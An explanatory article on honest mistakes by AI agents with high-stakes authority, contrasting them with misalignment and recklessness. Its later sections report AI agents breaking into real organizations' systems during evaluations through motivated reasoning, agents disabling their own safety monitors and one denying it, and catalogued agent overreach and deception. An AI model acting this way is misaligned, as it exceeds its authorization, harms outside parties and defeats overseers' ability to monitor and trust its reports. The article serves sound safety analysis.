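# Honest mistakes by capable AI agents given high-stakes authority

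## AI agents, authority and the risk of error

An AI agent makes an honest mistake when it pursues the goal its operators set and causes harm without knowing that it will. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent the worst harms from very capable AI, gives the example of an agent that runs a power grid. The agent overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance. The line burns out, and people lose their electricity. The agent's goal is sound, and the outage happens because it controls the grid but lacks a fact about the line.

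Researchers are already building agents for work of this kind. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) lists several, including Grid-Agent, which plans and validates corrections when a power grid goes outside its operating limits, and can roll them back. Rolling back a correction can restore a switch setting, but it can't repair a line that has already burned out.

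### What an agent is, and what authority adds

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own. On its own, the model answers questions. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools (a web browser, a database, a payment system, a power grid's control software) and running it in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the situation, and writes out an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and reports the result. The model uses that report to choose the next action, and the loop continues until the task is done or someone stops it. Agents can "work on a problem for you for hours, days", says the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety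 Report, a review backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) defines a system as planning like an agent if it has objectives, uses a model of the world to work out how to reach them, and then carries out the plan. The world model is the system's representation of how things stand and what its actions would cause. The objectives, the planning and the world model can each go wrong while the others are fine. In the grid example, the objective is right and the plan is sensible given the world model, but the world model represents a worn line as sound. A better planner using the same world model might still have overloaded the line.

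Authority is permission to take actions that have effect without a person approving each one. It is separate from ability. A highly capable model has no authority over the grid if it only drafts switching orders for an engineer to sign. A thermostat cannot plan, but it does have authority over a boiler. Authority also varies in degree, depending on how many switches a system can operate, how much money it can spend and how many hours it can run before anyone checks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early research agenda for the field, says that a system that only makes recommendations has fairly limited potential for harm, whereas one that directly controls an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

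In another of DeepMind's examples, an AI system mistook a sarcastic remark for serious advice and repeated its suggestion to add glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. That answer causes harm only if someone reads it, believes it and acts on it, and most people will not believe it. A wrong action, like the one that burned out the line, can cause harm without anyone believing it first. It has already happened by the time anyone learns of it, and correcting the error afterward does not restore the line.

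In practice the difference is one of degree. An engineer who signs every order without reading it is not much of a check. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that if the human's part in a process does not meaningfully constrain what the whole system does, it may not matter whether a human or a machine performs it. He also thinks efficiency will plausibly push toward fuller automation, because humans slow down fast systems. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) describes agents as designed to act without human oversight of each action, and concludes that safety concerns rise as people cede control. Bengio argues that more autonomous agents must be far more reliable before they are deployed, or users cannot trust them with their credentials, the passwords and access rights that let an agent act in their name.

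### Severe harm and existential catastrophe

Shah and colleagues aim to prevent *severe harm*, which they define as incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold for society to decide and mark only the two ends of the scale. Any harm that happens regularly falls below the threshold. A self-driving car crash does not count, because cars with human drivers crash fatally all the time. Risks that would permanently destroy humanity fall clearly above it. An ordinary power cut is harmful but not severe by this standard, so the grid example illustrates how a mistake works and leaves open how large one could get.

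Carlsmith's figures give a rough sense of the middle of the scale. He uses $1 trillion of damage as his threshold for a high-impact AI failure. Of three disasters he lists for comparison, Hurricane Katrina cost about $160 billion and Chernobyl about $770 billion, while only Covid-19 passed the threshold, at about $16 trillion in the United States alone.

Severe harm is treated separately because developers can't learn from it in the usual way. With most technologies, they can release a product in stages, watch what goes wrong and fix it, an approach that Shah and colleagues call "observe and mitigate". This doesn't work when even the first failure would be unacceptable. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out by theoretical analysis, in which an error would have been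 an honest mistake.

*Existential catastrophe* is the extreme case. Carlsmith takes the term from the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish three forms: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. All three are permanent, which severe harm need not be. Covid-19, for example, was severe by almost any definition but not existential.

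Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a failure can end in existential catastrophe through some disaster only if the harm spreads, efforts to interrupt it fail, and survival or recovery then fails as well. Each step needs its own argument. Even an unprecedented global disaster would not automatically kill everyone, since people live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances and some could adapt. Evidence that agents make errors, including very expensive ones, therefore supports only the beginning of this sequence.

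### Accidents, misuse and structure

Researchers worried about error long before anyone gave language models tools. Amodei and colleagues discussed it as a problem of *accidents*, meaning unintended and harmful behavior that comes from how people designed or trained a system. They illustrated the sources of accidents with an imaginary cleaning robot. The designer may have specified the wrong objective, so that a robot rewarded for finding no messes disables its own vision. Or the objective may be right but impractical to check often, so the robot has to work out from limited feedback that a stray candy wrapper is trash and a stray cellphone is not. Or the objective may be right, and the robot would behave correctly if its beliefs were perfect, but it has learned from too little or badly chosen data. It might then put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or carry habits from an office onto a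 factory floor where they are dangerous.

A cleaning robot that puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet because it doesn't know the danger has made an honest mistake. A robot that blinds itself so that it sees no mess is doing exactly what its faulty objective rewards. The word "accident" covers both, but they have to be prevented in different ways. Better data about outlets would help only the first robot.

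Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the prevailing approach divided AI risk into accidents and misuse. Their typical accident is a self-driving car that crashes because it misunderstands its surroundings. Misuse means people using a system unethically, in the clearest cases with malice. They thought this division was incomplete and added a *structural* perspective, which considers the incentives and pressures around a technology as well as the immediate cause of harm.

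The fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 was in large part the result of a human decision about which safety checks to leave on. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the project. Human decisions can contribute to AI agents' honest mistakes in the same way, since somebody decides how much authority an agent gets.

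The word "honest" describes the agent and does not excuse the company that deployed it. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, makes a similar point about the older word "accident" in a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He says that the Boeing 737 MAX incidents count as accidents and that people do blame Boeing for them.

More recent schemes split the accident category. The International AI Safety Report for 2026 sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to ASIS International's *2026 International Safety Report*. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report treats unreliable performance and loss of control as separate kinds of malfunction, and finds that no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.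 DeepMind's paper keeps misuse and structural risks, and similarly splits accidents into misalignment, where a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm.

### What the argument about power-seeking leaves out

Misalignment has had a detailed argument for existential catastrophe built around it, and honest error falls outside that argument. Carlsmith's version has six premises, each conditional on the ones before. In shortened form, he argues that by 2070:

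1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan, and that represent accurately what gaining power would let them do.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, because of problems with their objectives, and will together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
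5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance of all this at about 5% in 2021, and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Premises 1 and 2 also largely apply to honest mistakes, since capable agents have to exist and be worth deploying before they can make serious errors. From premise 3 onward, the argument depends on faulty objectives, so it doesn't cover an agent with the right objective and a false belief. The damage in premise 4 comes from power-seeking that faulty objectives produce, and premises 5 and 6 concern the consequences of that power-seeking.

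Carlsmith distinguishes misaligned behavior from failures of competence. He imagines a designer who wants an AI system to make money on the stock market, but the system loses money because it wrongly predicts whether a stock will rise or fall. If it was trying to make money, he writes, "its behavior was unintended but not misaligned," because the fault lay in its competence. Misaligned behavior is unintended but competent, more like an employee stealing from the company than one giving a bad presentation. He admits that he has no rigorous account of the distinction and doubts that it will always be easy to draw.

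Carlsmith also uses a power grid as an example. Its designers intend the system to supply towns A and B, but its faulty objectives make it supply only town A during certain storms. Town B loses power, as DeepMind's customers do when their line burns out, but the repairs have little in common because Carlsmith's system needs different objectives and DeepMind's needs a maintenance record.

Solving alignment would therefore not remove the risk of error. Carlsmith calls a system "fully aligned" if no physically possible input would cause misaligned behavior. He notes that even such a system could make a mistake, be deceived, or act in a way that leads to catastrophe. His example is a machine that faithfully tries to make as many paperclips as possible for its paperclip-loving creator, but in some circumstances ends up minimizing paperclips and killing the creator.

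Refuting the argument about power-seeking would not remove the risk either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power helps with many goals but denies that this shows AI agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. He argues partly that language models already understand well what people mean and value. When he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Even if he is right, an agent that understands very well what its operators want can still be wrong about the condition of a transmission line.

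Carlsmith gives a reason to worry less about systems that do not seek power. The harm they cause "is more easily limited by the power they already have", and they will not fight to keep that power when people try to stop them. Nuclear contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it does not try to avoid the cleaning. This seems right for most mistakes. If operators notice an overloaded line, they can tell the grid agent to stop, and it will. But in high-stakes work people may already have given the agent a great deal of power, and stopping it helps only if that also stops the damage. Carlsmith himself mentions pathogens and computer viruses as harmful things that spread without any intelligence of their own. If an agent released a pathogen or virus by mistake, it could obey every order to stop and the pathogen or virus would still spread.

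## How Google DeepMind defined mistakes and why it set them aside

Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan devotes about two pages to mistakes. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of the plan. Two steps in their reasoning are weaker for agents with authority than they first appear.

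### What counts as a mistake

The plan groups risks by what would prevent them. Misuse calls for defenses against a hostile user, and misalignment for defenses against a hostile AI system. Mistakes involve no hostile party, and Shah and colleagues name the complexity of the real world as their main cause. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the blog post that launched the plan, uses the older word "accidents" for the same area.

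A harmful output has to meet three conditions to count as a mistake:

- The AI system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm that the developer did not intend. If it did know, the case is misalignment.
- The user did not ask for the harm or intend it. If the user did, the case is misuse.
- The sequence of outputs was relatively short. If the harm built up over a long period, the case is a structural risk.

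"Short" here depends more on whether society stays roughly the same while the sequence runs than on the number of actions. A structural risk develops slowly enough that people have, in principle, plenty of time to counteract it. An agent that issues ten thousand bad switching orders in an afternoon would therefore seem to be making a mistake, while the problem would be structural if utilities spent ten years handing their control rooms over to agents and came to regret it.

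The condition about knowledge is harder to apply, because it isn't obvious what it means for a language model to know something. Shah and colleagues deal with this by asking where the reason for the harmful output lies. An *intrinsic* reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. The system doesn't have to be able to put it into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to detect it. An *extrinsic* reason lies in the outside world. In their example, an AI system makes a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and nobody has told the system. The joke is a mistake because the fact that makes it hurtful isn't in the model. By contrast, when a system rejects loan applicants because they belong to a minority group,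 the bias is in the system, and Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment even if nobody intended it.

An overseer who suspects misalignment can ask the system to describe the side effects of its plan. The system either answers honestly or decides to hide them, which would leave a trace in its internal workings. A system that is making a mistake can tell the overseer everything it knows and still leave out the harm. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that designs a new compound with destructive properties it did not expect. Examining the model would not reveal those properties. They say that establishing safety against mistakes requires looking at the setting in which the system operates.

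Google DeepMind describes its four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse. Other researchers divide the field differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has categories for misuse, misalignment and systemic risks but no separate one for mistakes, and notes that many of the more than 1,600 documented AI risks don't fit a single category.

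The blogger thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, calls the four areas "a taxonomy of fault" and points to a possible gap, where a person makes an understandable mistake and the AI system does exactly what that person asked. DeepMind's definition arguably covers this case if the system is also unaware of the error, since the definition doesn't depend on who went wrong first. It's less clear how to classify a system that notices the error and carries out the instruction anyway.

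### Why severe harm looked unlikely

Shah and colleagues first consider settings that already need defenses against adversaries. Those defenses should also protect against an agent's mistakes, because an attacker looks for the most damaging action available, while an agent that errs does damage only by accident.

In settings where error is a bigger concern than attack, the argument for setting mistakes aside rests on safety engineering. Shah and colleagues say that testing and similar practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect these practices to work about as well on AI mistakes. They admit that such harm is rare partly because the bar for "severe" is high. The comparison depends on agents erring about as often as people do, and in similar ways.

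Finally, DeepMind says that mistakes happen because a system lacks capabilities or information, so a large part of the solution is to make AI systems more capable, which many people are already working on. This is partly an argument about priorities. Someone who thought mistakes were more dangerous than DeepMind does could still accept it, because a safety team may add little to work that the whole industry is doing anyway.

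The conclusion is fairly cautious. Shah and colleagues call it "relatively implausible" that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm, give no probability, and assume that people will keep applying the usual precautions to AI systems. They also name two settings in which severe harm seems most plausible:

- **Harmful technologies.** An AI system doing new scientific research might develop something dangerous without realizing it. Their example is "mirror life", a danger that scientists have already warned about.
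- **Military applications.** The stakes are extreme, and competition could push armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks.

The general argument depends on people taking precautions, so it is weaker in both settings. Engineers can't guard against a hazard nobody has discovered, and a military that fears falling behind may skip precautions it knows about.

Shah and colleagues list three mitigations besides greater capability for cases that need more assurance. Developers can keep AI out of extremely high-stakes situations, use shields that verify each action is safe before it takes effect, and deploy systems in stages, raising the stakes as engineers find and fix problems.

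### Agents that already have the keys

Defenses against attackers will usually stop an outsider's mistake too. A chatbot with no access to a bank's payment system won't get into it by accident. But an agent with authority is already past those defenses, because its operators gave it access. An attacker who wants to burn out a transmission line first has to break into the control system, while DeepMind's grid agent could burn one out by mistake with an order it is authorized to give.

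But organizations have never trusted their insiders completely. Some require two people to approve a dangerous act, and others cap what one employee can spend. The DeepMind plan treats the AI system as an untrusted insider and recommends access controls, logs, audits and checks for unusual behavior. It proposes these as defenses against misalignment, but they also constrain an honest agent. In *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents*, Díaz and Olive (2025) similarly say that agents should have well-defined human controllers and carefully limited powers, and that people should be able to observe the agents' actions and planning.

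There is some evidence that insider safeguards catch mistakes. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe a prototype monitor that has analyzed a million tasks by coding agents and passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. DeepMind built it for agents that might be misaligned, but most of the events it flagged involved no hostile intent. They often came from an agent misinterpreting something or being too eager to achieve the user's goal. Some of the eager agents may have been reckless rather than honestly mistaken. The finding also covers only flagged events, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the monitor missed.

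An honest mistake can be hard for such a monitor to spot because it may look normal. The order that overloads a worn line could be identical to one the agent issued safely a month earlier. Two-person rules have a related weakness. They work against malice because two people seldom conspire, but they catch errors only if the second person knows or notices something the first does not. If both rely on the same out-of-date maintenance record, both will approve the order.

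Shah and Flynn accept delayed review for actions that are low-risk and reversible, and want to block particularly high-risk actions before they happen. This makes sense for mistakes too, but their plan bases the required level of prevention on how well a model could carry out an attack. The damage from a mistake depends much more on what the agent controls. For example, an agent that runs a power grid could black out a city by mistake even if it is very bad at hacking.

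Safeguards for human insiders also don't fully suit agents. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (Kahn, 2026), John Flynn, the company's vice president of security and privacy, says that permissions based on job roles can break down quickly because one agent may do work that belongs to several roles, and it may be unclear whom it is working for. Flynn wants permissions that change with the task, so that an agent could open a database for one job and lose access minutes later. He says DeepMind already has a significant part of its own controls in place.

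Other companies may be further behind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that existing cybersecurity frameworks were not designed for the challenges that agents create, including errors that compound over a long task until the agent acts outside its intended scope. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), mistakes by agents in real use have already deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. The agents had tools for irreversible actions, and any insider safeguards their operators had did not prevent the damage. These incidents fall far short of severe harm, but they suggest that we can't assume safeguards are in place just because security engineers know how to build them.

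### More capability, more authority

Greater capability prevents some mistakes. A better model can recognize that the advice to put glue on pizza was a joke. But in the funeral example, being better at telling jokes wouldn't help the model know where the user is. Shah and colleagues give a more serious example from medicine, where staff often pass on key information by word of mouth. An AI system that has access only to the digital records may make a poor decision, however well it reasons about them.

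A capable agent can also check with people before it acts. It might ask a nurse before changing a treatment because it knows hospital records are often incomplete, or request an inspection before putting a heavy load on an old line. Shah and colleagues suggest training AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action, though they present this as a way to make misalignment less dangerous. Dragan and colleagues also mention having a human check in on consequential actions.

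This is a good reply, and it probably covers many cases where the missing fact is easy to get. But the agent has to suspect that something is missing, and someone has to know the answer and be available in time. An agent that is confident the line is sound has no particular reason to ask. Its operators could make it ask before every important action, but they would be taking back much of the authority they gave it.

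Capability also affects how much authority people are willing to give a system. A misalignment scenario in the DeepMind plan gives an example. A system writes code that human programmers review, and once the developers are confident in its performance, they give it more permissions and less oversight. Their confidence is misplaced, because the system's goal is to get its code deployed whether or not the code is good. Developers would presumably do the same for a system whose goal really was to write good code, and they would have better reason to.

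Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many serious errors per decision as the old one, and its owners respond by letting it make a hundred times as many decisions. The total number of serious errors rises tenfold, and the damage rises by more than that if the new decisions are also more important. The argument from capability holds only if error rates fall faster than authority grows, and Shah and colleagues give no reason to expect that. Their advice to keep AI out of extreme-stakes situations would help, but it works by limiting authority, which developers' efforts to improve capability don't do.

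### Reactions and later plans

Mistakes received little attention when the paper came out. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* summarized the 145-page paper and mentioned mistakes in one line. thezvi criticized several other parts of the paper but largely agreed with its treatment of mistakes, arguing that without an intelligent adversary, people can use their own intelligence and the AI's to fix mistakes like any other problem. This argument is most convincing when there is time to notice a mistake and a chance to correct it.

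DeepMind does not appear to have changed its position since. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still called the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision. Unintended actions have a higher priority elsewhere in Google. Willison (2025) quotes a Google paper on agent security that lists "rogue actions", including unintended and harmful ones, as one of two primary concerns. The two positions are compatible, because a company can lose a great deal of data or money to an agent's mistake without the mistake severely harming humanity.

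Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's protocols for severe risks from its most advanced models, covers misuse, misalignment and the automation of machine learning research. Mistakes are not among its risk domains, although Google says it continues to assess whether to add others. Mistakes would be awkward to add because the framework is built mainly around capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without further safeguards. A model's ability to help make a biological weapon can serve as such a threshold, but honest mistakes have no obvious equivalent. Greater ability should make them rarer, and the harm they can do depends on the authority someone later gives the model.

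## Telling a mistake from misalignment and recklessness

Whether an act was an honest mistake depends on what the agent knew. A worn transmission line burns out the same way whether the agent didn't know it was worn or had read the maintenance notice an hour earlier, and the log of switching orders may be identical. But the two cases need different fixes, so the distinction matters even to people who don't want to blame the agent.

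Criminal courts have long made this kind of judgment about people. Section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states, distinguishes four states of mind. People act *purposely* if they want the result, and *knowingly* if they are practically certain that it will follow, even if they would rather it didn't. They act *recklessly* if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregard it, and *negligently* if they should have been aware of such a risk but weren't. Someone who causes harm without even being negligent has usually committed no crime.

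The Code also has a rule for people who avoid finding things out. A person who is aware of a high probability that some fact is true counts as knowing it, unless they actually believe it is false. That exception is a problem for AI agents, because an agent that reasons at length may convince itself of something false.

Judges and jurors infer that someone consciously disregarded a risk by drawing on a lifetime of experience with how people think. Nobody has that experience with AI agents, and it is often impossible to say whether an agent consciously registered a warning. So it makes sense to use "recklessness" a little more broadly for them, to mean going ahead despite available signs that an act may cause serious harm.

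### Four ways to burn out a line

Consider four versions of the grid agent. Each gives the same order, and the same line burns out.

| The agent | Nearest level in the Model Penal Code | DeepMind's category | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Uninformed*: nobody told it about the maintenance | Below negligence | Mistake | Give it the maintenance records |
| *Dismissive*: it had the record, but training had taught it to discount such records | Negligence | Misalignment | Fix the training |
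| *Gambling*: it noticed that the line might fail and went on | Recklessness | Misalignment | Fix the training, and block risky orders |
| *Hostile*: it wanted the outage | Purpose | Misalignment | Take away its authority |

The uninformed agent is the one in DeepMind's original example, and the hostile agent is what most people imagine when they hear "misaligned". The gambling agent doesn't want the outage and isn't certain that one will happen. If it were practically certain, it would be acting knowingly, which is more culpable than acting recklessly.

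The dismissive agent is the difficult one to classify. Suppose its developers trained it in a simulator where maintenance notices were usually out of date, and rewarded it for keeping the power on. It would learn to ignore the notices. When it overloaded the real line, it wouldn't be hiding anything and wouldn't want to cause harm. Most people would call the agent or its developers careless.

The agent is misaligned by DeepMind's definition. Its habit of discounting notices is an intrinsic reason, meaning one that lies in the model or its training, so the agent "knows" about the habit roughly the way people "know" about their unconscious biases. The definition is sensible for engineers, who can hope to find such a fault by examining the model.

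Under this definition, DeepMind's claim that mistakes are unlikely to cause severe harm covers only harm whose cause lies outside the model. Much of what people call AI error, including bad habits from training, falls under misalignment, which DeepMind treats as a serious danger. Someone who worries mainly about careless agents may therefore disagree with DeepMind less than they think.

The distinction is hard to apply consistently, though. DeepMind's example of a present-day mistake is the system that took a joke about glue on pizza seriously. The joke was in the system's input, but the system presumably missed the sarcasm because of its training. If a probe had found that the model represented the remark as a joke, the case would arguably be misalignment, so calling it a mistake without running the probe is a guess.

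### Anthropic's change of mind

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to make this judgment publicly in 2026, and it changed its answer within six weeks. The company had been testing Claude on exercises in which a model tries to break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding with an outside contractor. In six of about 141,000 test runs the company reviewed, Claude models got into the systems of three real organizations.

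Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) attributed this mainly to the misconfigured test. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said that the instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated, and that no model had pursued a goal of its own. On this account, Claude resembled the uninformed grid agent, except that its operators had given it false information rather than omitting a relevant fact.

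Some details in the July account already fit poorly with an honest mistake. Early in its run, a model called Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that everything was staged, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, although that was the correct year. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that it had reached real systems and continued.

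By August 31, in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was blaming motivated reasoning and recklessness as well as poor operational security. It still could not say how far the models had worked out that they were online, or whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs. On September 9 Anthropic published a full assessment, which also covered a fourth incident that it had since discovered. It admitted that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only basis was what Claude said. It now attributed the behavior to two forms of misalignment:

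- **Biased reasoning**, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness**, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could lead to harm.

### What the tests found

During the incident, Mythos 5 received a long series of tool results, many of which pointed to the real internet. Researchers showed each result on its own to separate instances of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The separate instances judged that 79% of the results came from a real system. In the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly reached that conclusion for only three results, or 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

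Mythos 5 was evidently able to recognize the signs. But the comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias. The researchers directly asked the separate instances a question, while nobody asked Mythos 5 anything during its run. The separate instances also hadn't read the earlier context, in which the operators said there was no internet access. An agent that reasonably trusts its operators would explain away some evidence that contradicts them.

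Another test is harder to explain in this way. Anthropic paused the record of the incident at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the figure had dropped to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model carried out the plan around action 1,400. The operators' false statement was there from the start, and the evidence against it kept growing, so the model should have become less confident that nothing was real. Some of the later decline came after the model's context was automatically compressed, but the steepest part came before that.

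The researchers then replayed the episode from just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, adding signs to the record that the systems were real. With these signs, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the signs had almost no effect on what it did. It took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system, pointed to a fake one, or was absent.

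One might expect an agent to stop making an honest mistake once it has the information it lacked. The grid example supports this, since the uninformed agent stops overloading the line after being told that it is worn.

 In Mythos 5, a corrected belief mostly left the behavior alone.

When the researchers added a line stating that Mythos 5 was contacting a live machine on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route every time, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Without that line, it had continued despite strongly suspecting that the machine was live. In the Code's terms, that is closer to recklessness than to knowledge or purpose.

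Part of the explanation may be momentum. A reminder of which systems were within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it was the latest entry in the record, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. The Code's four levels don't obviously cover this, because they assume a mind that holds on to a warning for more than a few steps.

### Different models, different errors

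Opus 4.7 made a different mistake when it assumed that the target company had agreed to take part. Asked during the replays whether the company was real, it said yes 89% of the time, so adding proof of this barely changed how often it engaged with the company's systems (about 67% of replays, against 69% before). A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

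This is much more like a mistake, since the behavior depended on a false belief and mostly disappeared when the belief did. But Opus 4.7 had hardly examined the belief. It questioned its authorization in only 1.5% of replays, and when researchers asked who had authorized it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Anthropic calls this reckless, though under the Code "negligent" might be more accurate.

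The third model, an unreleased one used for research, did try to find out whether it was on the real internet. It ran a long series of tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It stopped later, when it recognized a real company's name. Replays from the same point make this look less like an honest mistake followed by a proper correction, because the model backed off within ten turns in only 5.5% of them. It also had a reason to favor the replica explanation, since its assigned target had gone offline and it had no approved way to give up. When the researchers added instructions that let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, within four turns of losing the target.

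*Motivated misreading* of this kind falls between ignorance and knowledge. The agent has the evidence and can interpret it correctly in other circumstances, but here it reads the evidence in whatever way lets the task continue. If the resulting belief is sincere, the Code's exception applies and the agent doesn't know that it is harming anyone, though it could still be negligent.

It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was sincere. It admitted possible harm more often when researchers told it that operators would not read the answer (27% of the time, against 13%). A tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences also produced signs that Mythos 5 thought its surroundings were real at 44 of the 234 actions where its written reasoning called them simulated. But such tools can invent things, and Anthropic treats their output as weak evidence. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5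 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

Anthropic's explanation of the bias makes this case resemble that of the dismissive grid agent. Many of Claude's training exercises take place in simulations, so the models may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behavior on the grounds that nothing was real, which was true in those episodes. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it concluded that leaving out some early exercises in respecting limits had been a mistake and had probably made Mythos 5 worse. So even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, this would probably still count as misalignment under DeepMind's definition, because the belief partly came from training.

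A separate set of tests further weakens the original explanation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and affected real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so a connection left open by accident can't explain those runs.

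### Agents that weakened their monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported a related problem in which two of its agents had disabled or weakened safety-monitoring systems while working on internal coding jobs. In the first case, described in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), an agent with instructions not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off security alerts. In the second, an agent removed its monitor while copying code from another project. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) also reports that this agent later denied removing the monitor.

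The first case could be an honest misreading. If the alerts went out as chat messages, an agent might have thought the instruction covered them. The denial makes the second case look worse, since people who deny something usually know they did it. That inference is weaker for a language model, because models also give false accounts of their work without any apparent motive. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation and had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring. Leaving the question open was probably wise, given what happened to Anthropic's first explanation.

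METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, takes an agent's knowledge into account when it scores incidents. Its *Progress Report* (2026) defines *overreach* by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the user's intended scope and boundaries. A second score, for *deception*, covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* applies both scores to 44 cases, and 25 of them involve some overreach and some deception.

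METR sorts each incident into one of four tiers by the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop it. An AI grader then places the incident within its tier, judging overreach by how hard it would have been for a person to achieve the same thing. Neither step measures how much the agent knew. METR judges that earlier, when it decides that the agent acted deliberately and that the incident belongs in the catalogue. It often has to decide this from a short public description. The grader is Claude Opus 4.7, and seven of the 44 incidents come from that model's own documentation.

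Because the catalogue collects deliberate overreach, it can't show what share of harmful acts are honest mistakes, but it does offer some evidence about motive. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overreached or deceived to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. Many of these agents seem to resemble the gambling grid agent more than the hostile one.

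### What could establish an honest mistake

An agent's own account can't settle whether it made an honest mistake, because a truthful agent, a self-deceived one and a lying one would all say that they didn't know. Pressing the agent doesn't help much either. In one replay, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and kept going. Confessions are also unreliable, because a pointed question can push a model into admitting more than it believed at the time.

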